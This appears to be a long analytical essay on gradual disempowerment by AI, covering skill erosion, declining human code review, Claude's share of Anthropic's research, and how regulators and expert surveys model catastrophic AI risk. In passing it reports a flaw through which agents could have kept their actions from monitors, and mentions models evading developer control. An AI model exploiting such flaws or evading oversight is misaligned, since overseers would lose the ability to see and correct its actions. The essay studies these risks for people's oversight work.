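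Even less would prompt a response at a benefits office. Its drafts are accurate, claimants get their money sooner, and no model has escaped containment. Journalists and regulators were also watching the two companies, and each company could halt a training run on its own. Thousands of offices that use AI systems would each have to notice the problem and give up a benefit. The evidence from two firms over a few months is therefore a weak guide to whether resistance would slow delegation across a society.

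### Drift behind the documents

Anthropic's decision has a date, but gradual drift may have preceded it. Williams and Freund's doubts about a pause suggest that the promise may already have been weak before February. The blogger thezvi suggests in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company may have been relying in practice on arguments it found reasonable before it said so. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. The documents show when the promise formally ended, but not when staff stopped expecting the company to keep it.

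There is weaker evidence that review has become nominal. De Troya and colleagues found pressure toward nominal review at the Dutch municipality that uses Avola, but did not show that caseworkers there had stopped checking. The Straits Times reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaw, though the evaluators had not verified this. Such a flaw can leave monitoring weaker than the rules suggest without anyone deciding to weaken it, but it is a software fault and doesn't show that people had become less careful.

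The record of 2026 probably makes decisions look more important than they are, because decisions produce documents. Anthropic published three further versions of its policy in April and May, each with the changes marked. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also archives, with dates, safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. An outsider can therefore track changes to the written rules almost month by month. To detect drift, they would need internal records of how long staff spend on each review and how often a review changes anything.

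### Tracing transfers of authority

Researchers could settle much of this by following a sample of organisations for several years. They should choose the organisations at random, before anyone knows how they will turn out, because AI companies that publish their policies and firms whose mistakes end up in court are unusual. The sample should also include some organisations that have refused AI systems.

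For each task, the researchers would look for the formal date, when a rule, contract or access permission changed, and the practical date, when people stopped being able to change the outcome or stopped trying. The researchers could estimate the practical date from the time reviewers spend on each draft, the share of drafts they alter and the share of planted errors they catch.

| What the dates show | What it means for a model |
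|---|---|
| Practical control changes soon after a formal decision | An event tree can count the decisions |
| Practical control changes first, and a formal decision follows | An event tree starts too late |
| Practical control changes, but the rules never do | The model needs an ageing barrier or a feedback loop |

With 100 independent transfers of authority, researchers could estimate how common each pattern was to within about 10 percentage points. Transfers within one organisation tend to be similar, so researchers would learn more from one transfer in each of 100 organisations than from twenty in each of five.

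They should also record every attempt to take authority back, what prompted it and whether it lasted. The ten-delegation calculation depended heavily on whether supporters or opponents of delegation got repeated chances, and these records would show which side gets them in practice. Suppose organisations took back 30 per cent of tasks in the year after a visible failure, but only 2 per cent in a year without one. People would then be resisting mostly where something had gone wrong, and a process in which every delegation succeeds would meet little opposition. If the two rates were similar, Jedlička's objection would be much stronger. The researchers could check whether the organisations that had delegated most were least likely to take anything back, as they would be if resistance loses leverage as delegation grows.

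## Can the rate of erosion be measured?

An analyst who knows whether people lose control of a task by decision or by drift still needs to know how fast they lose it. A model of an ageing barrier requires the yearly rise in its failure rate, and a feedback model requires rates of learning and forgetting. An agency that waits for a warning sign needs to know how much time will remain when the sign appears.

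Supporters of these models can point out that nuclear engineers also started with rough figures, since Vesely's team used experts' estimates of ageing rates. Critics doubt that anyone can find such rates for human oversight. A pump of a given type wears out in much the same way from one decade to the next, but the AI systems that people supervise change every few months. Paz argues that the causes of AI harm are too unstable for prediction.

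The evidence is easy to misread because studies measure three different things. Delegation is the share of the work that AI systems do. Unaided skill is how well people do the work without AI. Recoverability is whether people could take the work back, which depends on staff, time and authority as well as skill. It matters most for gradual disempowerment. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a person can intervene only if they have both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to act on it.

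Suppose two benefits offices each handle 1,000 claims a day. In the first, an AI system decides 95 per cent of claims, but the office has kept 90 trained caseworkers on other duties, and each could decide eight claims a day. In the second, an AI system decides 60 per cent, and 40 caseworkers decide the rest at ten a day each. The first office has delegated more and its staff are slower, but without AI it could decide 720 claims a day, while the second could decide 400.

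### Doctors, students and pilots

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. It compares 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres adopted it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

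A change in patients or workload could explain part of this fall. Even if AI caused all of it, two periods can't establish a rate. If detection fell once and then levelled off, the doctors would still find adenomas in 22.4 per cent of examinations a year later, but if the same proportional fall recurred every three months, they would find them in only 11 per cent. The study measures unaided skill rather than recoverability, which was probably still high because the doctors went on performing some examinations without AI and could have gone back to doing them all that way, with somewhat worse results.

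*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers scored 127 per cent higher in practice and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

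Because it was randomised, this study gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than the other. But the students were still learning the material, so the exam shows skill they failed to gain rather than skill they lost. A forgetting rate calibrated on such a result, as one of Park and colleagues' rates is, may therefore not describe forgetting. The two chatbots used the same underlying model but had very different effects, so there may be no single rate of erosion from "using AI".

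Skills within one job can fade unevenly too. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots still handled the controls and scanned the instruments fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. The study had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it can't show how fast their skills declined. But it suggests that a benefits office should test caseworkers on spotting unusual claims as well as processing ordinary ones.

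### What people hand over to Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in ordinary AI use by having AI models classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They define people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for these harms.

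About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. Fewer had severe potential to distort value judgements or actions. The researchers also found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following Claude's advice may not come back to say so.

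The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up roughly 40 per cent of all use. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them, or asked it whether to shower or eat first.

Most of this is evidence about delegation. The study also rated users' dependence, with "cannot function without AI" as the most severe level. It inferred these ratings from what users wrote in one conversation and did not test how they managed without Claude, so the ratings don't directly measure recoverability.

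The rates are also less precise than the large sample suggests. In a check, more than 95 per cent of the AI model's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, which is a loose test for rare cases. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases in a sample of this size, compared with the roughly 1,140 severe cases of potential belief distortion it reported. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as highly precise estimates.

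The trend analysis covers more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from about June 2025, although it stayed below 10 per cent. A shift towards riskier subjects can't explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

The mix of people giving ratings may have changed, though. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are potentially disempowering and 450 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model prevents 300 of the complaints, the potentially disempowering share rises from 5 to 7 per cent, even though the number of such conversations is still 50.

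Users also gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs up more often than average. An agency that relied on complaints to detect growing dependence might therefore miss it.

Delegation can also fall. Anthropic separately tracks whether users hand a task to Claude or work on it with Claude. In November 2025 the share of conversations in which users handed over the task fell by 4 percentage points to 45 per cent, while the share in which they worked with Claude rose to 52 per cent. Anthropic had changed the product during this period, so the reversal may be weak evidence of what people wanted to delegate.

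### When code outgrows its reviewers

Software companies keep unusually good records of human review. A programmer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which a colleague normally checks before the change takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year.

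By the end of the study, AI was writing about 90 per cent of pull requests. The company was producing 3.1 times as many of them as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39 per cent | About 21 per cent |
| Automated AI review | About 19 per cent | About 84 per cent |

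People were still reviewing more than before. If the first column describes early 2025, then for every 100 pull requests at that time there were 310 by the end, and the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. For example, the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. The researchers caution that such measures miss many defects and give little indication of how hard the code will be to maintain.

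An ageing rate calculated from the table could reflect the company's decisions as well as gradual drift. If all of the fall in human review happened in the ten months after the goal was set, it averaged 2.1 percentage points a month, and at that pace human review would disappear in less than three more years. But the company had also decided to approve some pull requests automatically, and it could reverse that decision or extend it to all pull requests the next day. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the software company StrongDM has gone further and instructs its AI agents that people must not review code at all. An average rate across companies would combine such decisions with gradual drift.

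The study doesn't test recoverability, but its figures give a rough idea of how much extra reviewing it would take. To get back to 89 per cent coverage without reducing output, the company's reviewers would have to check 31 per cent more pull requests. To get back to commenting on 39 per cent of pull requests, they would have to comment on 86 per cent more of them than they do now. The company could also restore the old coverage by submitting fewer pull requests, but it would lose some of the extra output it had wanted.

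Comparisons between groups can easily exaggerate the effect of AI. A broader analysis, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), examines public software projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30 per cent of those from "fleet operators", a term that suggests contributors who run many AI agents. The gap between the groups is about 50 percentage points, but the review rate for fleet operators fell by nearer 20 points, from about half in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

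### Who leads the research at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90 per cent of the work, which means it does large parts of it under close human direction. Claude isn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

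Claude also helped produce these figures. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff performed the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

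Two figures six months apart are also not enough to determine how fast the share is rising. A straight line from 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August would reach 90 per cent after another fifteen months. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, would reach 90 per cent in five or six months.

Outside evaluators have had trouble interpreting the evidence too. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had extensive access, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, so readers can't judge it.

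The 26 per cent measures delegation, not whether staff could do the same research without Claude or how well they supervise it. Anthropic has published some figures on supervision. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents are at work at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform, and that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, go to people. That may be enough if the monitors select transcripts well, which can't be judged from the count alone.

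The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so staff could probably not take back all of Claude's work and keep up the current pace. They may not need to keep it up, because slower AI research might do no harm and is something Amodei has called for. A recovery test at Anthropic could therefore have a lower pass mark than one at a benefits office, where slower decisions leave families without money.

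### Personal skill and collective influence

Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. By this test, losing the ability to navigate by the stars does not disempower people who use GPS.

Conversely, people can lose influence while keeping their skills. A government funded by AI profits could listen to voters less even if they were as good as ever at judging a budget, and no test of individual voters would detect the change.

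Sharma and colleagues suggest how individuals' reliance on AI could affect a whole society. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams produce work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, but win because they are faster, economically and culturally important work could drift away from what people want. Counting jobs would not reveal the problem, because every team would still include a person.

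Researchers could measure influence more directly by recording how many objections to an AI system's decisions reach a person with the authority to change them, and how many lead to a change. Moon and Boudreaux's metrics would help on boards that take formal votes, but much delegation happens without a vote.

### The records that would have to exist

Researchers would need to collect several data series from the same organisations and report each separately, because one can rise while another falls.

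| Series | What to record | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The share of each kind of decision that AI systems make, with and without human review | Monthly |
| Unaided skill | The same people's results on comparable cases without AI, starting before adoption | Yearly |
| Recoverability | The output, delay and cost when the AI system is off, and whether staff had the authority to switch it off | Yearly, in unannounced drills |
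| Response to objections | How many objections reach a person with authority, and how many change the outcome | Monthly |

The starting date matters because researchers need a comparison group of people who haven't yet adopted AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Only 113 of the 564 developers in their main sample never adopted the tools, and in a few years there may be hardly any such people left to compare with.

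Short studies can also miss most of an effect. The developers submitted about 12 per cent more pull requests when they started using AI, but about twice as many after nine months. Skill loss might build up the same way, or it might stop early.

A longer series of tests would also narrow the estimate. Suppose an office's average score on unaided cases falls by 2 points a year, and each yearly test is typically off by 3 points. After six tests, researchers could be fairly sure that skill was declining, but the margin of error on the rate would be about plus or minus 1.4 points a year. The staff could then take anywhere from 9 to 50 years to lose 30 points. Twelve tests would reduce the margin to half a point and the range to between 12 and 20 years.

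Testing more offices would reduce the margin of error sooner. If skill declined at the same underlying rate in sixteen offices and their test errors were independent, six tests at each would reduce the margin from 1.4 points to 0.35. In practice, the rate would differ between offices, which would make the average less certain, but comparing them could show which practices protect skill.

Some effects would still take years to appear. If a tenth of the caseworkers leave each year, 59 per cent of the original group remain after five years and 35 per cent after ten. A five-year study would therefore mostly test people who learned the job before AI arrived. Their replacements may never acquire the same skills, as the exam results of Bastani's students suggest, so ten years is a more realistic minimum.

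Critics are right that AI would change a great deal in that time. One group of researchers tried to estimate how much three new AI models had each added to output, but a made-up release date, in a month with no new model, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Researchers are unlikely to find a constant rate of erosion that holds for every AI system. They could still estimate a rate for a particular kind of office, AI system and practice routine, and revise it every year or two. An analyst could use such a rate to forecast a few years ahead, but would have little reason to extend it to 2060.

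The series would also have to extend beyond software to banks, hospitals, newsrooms, schools, courts and benefits offices. Software companies will probably have long series first, because their systems already log every review. But they can hire reviewers from a large labour market and undo many mistakes by restoring an earlier version of the code. A court that had lost its experienced clerks could not replace them or reverse its mistakes as easily, so researchers would need data from courts to estimate their rate of decline.

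## Does risk management need a probability of catastrophe?

A government could know exactly how fast caseworkers lose their skills and still not know how likely its society is to lose control of its institutions. Some researchers want an estimate of that probability so that regulators can restrict AI systems whose risk exceeds a set limit. Others doubt that anyone can produce a meaningful estimate. They would rather monitor indicators, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and make sure that people could take the work back from AI systems.

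The choice matters because regulators can easily overlook a risk that has no estimated probability or date. The first laws on advanced AI mostly deal with harm that happens all at once.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which an AI model does one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The law sets a minimum for the damage column in Kaplan and Garrick's table but no figure for the probability column.

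Gradual disempowerment falls outside this definition. If 1,000 public offices each suffered two million dollars of damage because their staff could no longer manage without AI, the total would be two billion dollars, twice the legal threshold, but no single incident would come near it. A loss of political influence would not count even if it happened in a single incident, because it is neither an injury nor damage to property.

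*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes New York's RAISE Act as part of the same move towards enforceable limits. The Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms, such as automated crime and AI-assisted bioweapons, and to report critical safety incidents. A benefits office that slowly loses the ability to decide claims is not a large AI developer and has no such incident to report.

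The EU's rules leave more room for a slow process. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to society as a whole, and a code of practice sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply. The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so a developer could add gradual disempowerment to its list. But the developer would assess only its own model, while the process could involve many suppliers and thousands of offices that never signed the code.

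For each systemic risk, the code requires developers to model how harm could come about and to estimate the risk, although the estimate can be qualitative. The modelling has to be "state of the art", but the code doesn't define this phrase, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it should mean.

### What 22 experts said about risk models

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance to identify the open questions. Their paper covers catastrophic misuse of AI in cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and some forms of loss of control. It does not cover the displacement of workers, though some of the methodological questions may also apply there.

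The paper compares two proposals. One is scenario-based estimation, in which the analyst estimates how often attackers make an attempt, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do, and then how much AI raises each figure. Suppose attackers make 50 attempts a year, succeed 2 per cent of the time and do 10 million dollars of damage with each success. The expected damage is then 10 million dollars a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected damage rises to 40 million. This is an event-based model, with each attempt as an initiating event.

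The other proposal uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that AI-enabled cyber threats will cross a preset limit. Such a network consists of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Each additional yes-or-no influence doubles the number of rows, so a variable with three influences needs eight rows and one with ten needs 1,024.

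The arrows also can't form a loop. An analyst who thinks that delegation weakens skill, which leads to more delegation, can give each year its own copy of the variables, as with yearly event trees.

Suppose the network has three yes-or-no variables: heavy delegation, weak skills and lax review. If each depends on all three a year earlier, the analyst needs three tables of eight rows, or 24 probabilities, for each yearly step. This is far more manageable than an event tree repeated for twenty years. If the relationships stay the same, the same 24 probabilities apply to every step. But if new AI systems change the relationships every year, twenty years require 480 probabilities, and there is hardly any data to estimate them from.

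Jackson and colleagues find that most current AI risk models are static, showing one likely attack against one assumed defence. They think modellers could add time steps or feedback, but this would require many more parameters and increase uncertainty. Modellers could instead keep a simple model and update it often, or simulate the actors with an agent-based model. Jackson and colleagues mention agent-based modelling only as an option and don't test it.

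Participants generally thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, should prompt an update, and that updating on a fixed schedule was not enough. A slow loss of skill might never trigger an update this way, so anyone modelling it would probably need fixed review dates too.

### Several models and nothing to test them on

The workshop came close to agreeing that the field needs several risk models instead of one. A model built for checking whether a risk exceeds a limit may be poor for finding which remedy would reduce it most. Having several models also lets people compare estimates. They have more reason to trust estimates that are similar across models with different structures, and when the estimates differ, modellers can look for the assumption responsible.

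Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging the results, as weather forecasters do with Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that are more likely to predict well. Forecasters can work out the weights because they find out the next day whether it rained. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so the weights would themselves be a matter of judgement.

The same gap makes it hard to validate any single model. An insurer can check a flood model against past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk modellers worry about have not happened. Cyberattacks have, but records of them rarely show what AI contributed. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend partial checks. For example, modellers can vary an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes, or use a randomised trial to test one step in the model, such as how much AI helps a novice hacker.

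Gradual disempowerment may be easier to check in this way than a bioweapon attack, because its early stages are ordinary and harmless enough to study. Researchers can switch off an office's AI system for a day and count the decisions. They can't observe the later stages, in which many such offices together leave people without influence over the state.

Modellers who lack enough experts have also used language models in their place. Jackson and colleagues report promising early results but warn of circularity, since the estimates come from the same kind of system that the modellers are assessing. Regulators who used such estimates to decide how much people should rely on AI would be delegating part of that decision to AI too.

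### What 272 experts estimated

Modellers who lack data can ask experts instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

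Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least 100 billion dollars in losses or the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that nobody introduced further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

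| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without further measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Power centralisation | 18.0 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6 per cent | 7 per cent |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage. Its probability falls by more than half, a larger proportion than for the other three. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find such risks more tractable, may know of measures already under way, or may have had more room to lower a high estimate. Another possible reason is that competition is dangerous because it discourages precautions, so asking experts to assume that organisations take precautions already removes part of the problem.

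Another of the 24 risks, loss of human agency, is that people delegate key decisions to AI and end up disempowered or less able to think for themselves. It was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent with pragmatic measures in place.

This is the closest the study comes to a probability of gradual disempowerment. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe spans several of the 24 risks, including power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, overreliance on AI and competitive dynamics. An analyst can't add up their probabilities, because one catastrophe could belong to several categories. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but only 10 per cent if they all described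 the same catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this combined probability and warn readers not to infer it.

### What the experts had in mind

The experts' written comments on loss of agency show that they had different outcomes in mind. One mentioned suicides linked to dependence on AI companions and put the chance of severe harm, the level below catastrophe, at 10 per cent. Another put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, or 5 per cent with pragmatic measures, citing gradual disempowerment and value lock-in. A third worried about millions of interacting AI agents that society depended on too heavily to switch off.

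An average of such answers may not be the probability of anything in particular. Suppose half the experts think only of mass deaths and give them a 2 per cent chance, while the other half think only of irreversible authoritarian rule and give it a 14 per cent chance. The average is 8 per cent, which no expert gave for either outcome. If both groups are right about the outcome they considered, the chance that at least one outcome occurs is between 14 and 16 per cent.

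The scale covers ten areas of harm, including democratic norms and human rights, but none for people's influence over the economy or culture. An expert who foresaw a prosperous society in which elections changed very little would have to decide whether that counted as a collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes grouped under "catastrophic" may not be equally bad, and that experts may find sudden harms easier to picture than gradual social changes.

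The five-year horizon may also hide a slow process. One expert expected people to neglect loss of agency over the next five years, which might be the only time they could still prevent the worst outcomes. If the harm came in 2040, a correct estimate for 2030 could be close to zero. When the experts were asked separately to name the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth of the 24, but it ranked only twentieth by severity, perhaps because the severity scale didn't capture what worried people about it.

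The estimates still have some value, because a large panel whose members could explain their ratings and read each other's reasons provides better evidence than one researcher's guess. But the experts were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried about it than other people. Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

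MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, compares the results with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years, which it says most established risk management frameworks would treat as intolerable. The full study cites American guidelines for dams as one example. Engineers can define dam failure and have records of past failures. The study describes 10 per cent as only a reference level for comparing risks, and says that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it.

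### Budgets and false precision

There is a strong practical argument for estimating a probability. Suppose a finance ministry has 10 million pounds to spend. One proposal would cut the yearly chance of a two-billion-pound cyberattack on a payment network from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, saving an average of 20 million pounds a year. Another would keep caseworkers in practice in case their AI system failed, but nobody has estimated the benefit. The ministry will probably fund the first proposal even if the second would do more good.

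The same thing can happen within AI risk assessment. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that covers only some scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk. If that bound exceeds a regulator's limit, the regulator has good reason to act, but if it doesn't, the regulator has learned little about whether the system is safe. Counting only cyberattacks and bioweapons in effect assigns a probability of zero to a slow loss of human influence, which is surely a worse estimate than a rough guess.

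Opponents reply that a law may treat a rough guess as if it were precise. If a company could release a model with an estimated risk of 9 per cent but not 11, it would have an incentive to look for assumptions that gave 9. Jackson and colleagues expect developers to face strong commercial pressure to present their risks as low. Workshop participants also doubted that more detailed models would help where data are poor, because extra detail can make a result look more accurate without making it so. The margin of error can also mislead, because it reflects differences between the experts' answers. For competitive dynamics it runs from 12.0 to 21.6 per cent, and it would be the same if all the experts had misunderstood the question in the same way.

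Indicators and drills avoid some of these problems because an auditor can check them, and a drill, like a bank supervisor's stress test, doesn't require an estimate of how likely a failure is. But the ministry still has to decide how much to spend on them. It could start by calculating how effective the drills would have to be to justify their cost. If losing the ability to decide claims by hand would cost 500 million pounds, spending 10 million on drills is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of that loss by more than 2 percentage points. Officials may be able to judge whether it would, even if they can't say whether the probability starts at 10 per cent or 40.

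This works for a benefits office because the ministry can put a price on late payments. It works less well for a whole society because people disagree about what influence over their government is worth in pounds. A legislature could instead set a minimum standard, such as requiring that officials always be able to run certain services without AI. It might protect a right in the same way, without first calculating its value.

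### Whether different models rank remedies alike

Part of this dispute can be tested. Jackson and colleagues argue that two risk models may be useful even if they disagree about the size of a risk, provided they agree on which remedies reduce it most. Suppose three teams model the same group of benefits offices and estimate the chance that most of the offices will be unable to work without AI by 2035. The figures in this table are invented.

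| Remedy | Event tree with ageing barriers | Feedback model | Agent-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| A yearly drill without AI | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Regular practice on whole claims | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| A minimum number of trained staff in every office | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

All three models rank the remedies in the same order, so a regulator who could afford only one would have good reason to choose the staffing rule if the costs were similar. But the models would disagree about what to do if the regulator had to keep the probability below 0.10. The offices need no remedy under the event tree, the staffing rule is enough under the agent-based model, and none of the remedies is enough under the feedback model. The models would therefore support a choice between remedies but not a numerical limit.

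Agreement between models means more when they rank more remedies, because it is less likely to happen by chance. Three remedies have six possible orders, so three models that ranked them at random would all agree once in 36 times. With five remedies, they would all agree once in 14,400 times.

The models also have to be built independently. If all three teams took their forgetting rate from the same study, a mistake in it could push them all towards the same ranking. AI risk modelling is still a small field. The workshop paper compares two proposals devised by some of its own authors, four of whom also co-wrote the Delphi study. A fair test would need teams that chose their own assumptions and didn't see each other's results until they had finished.

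Researchers could then test the ranking by randomly assigning 50 offices each to drills, practice and the staffing rule. After two years, they could switch off the AI without warning and see which group coped best. If the result matched the models' ranking, regulators could be more confident in using the models to choose remedies. If the models disagreed with each other or with the trial, there would be less reason to trust their rankings, and even less to trust their probabilities.

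A numerical limit is harder to justify, because the probabilities themselves must be about right. Its supporters could begin by testing short-term forecasts. If a model gives each of 100 benefits offices a 20 per cent chance of failing a drill next year, and the results are independent, about 20 should fail, with the number usually between 12 and 28. If 40 failed, the model would be badly wrong. Many rounds of accurate forecasts would justify using the model to set limits for offices of that kind. They would be much weaker support for a limit on society-wide disempowerment by 2060, because disempowerment also depends on elections, markets and courts, which the drills can't test.
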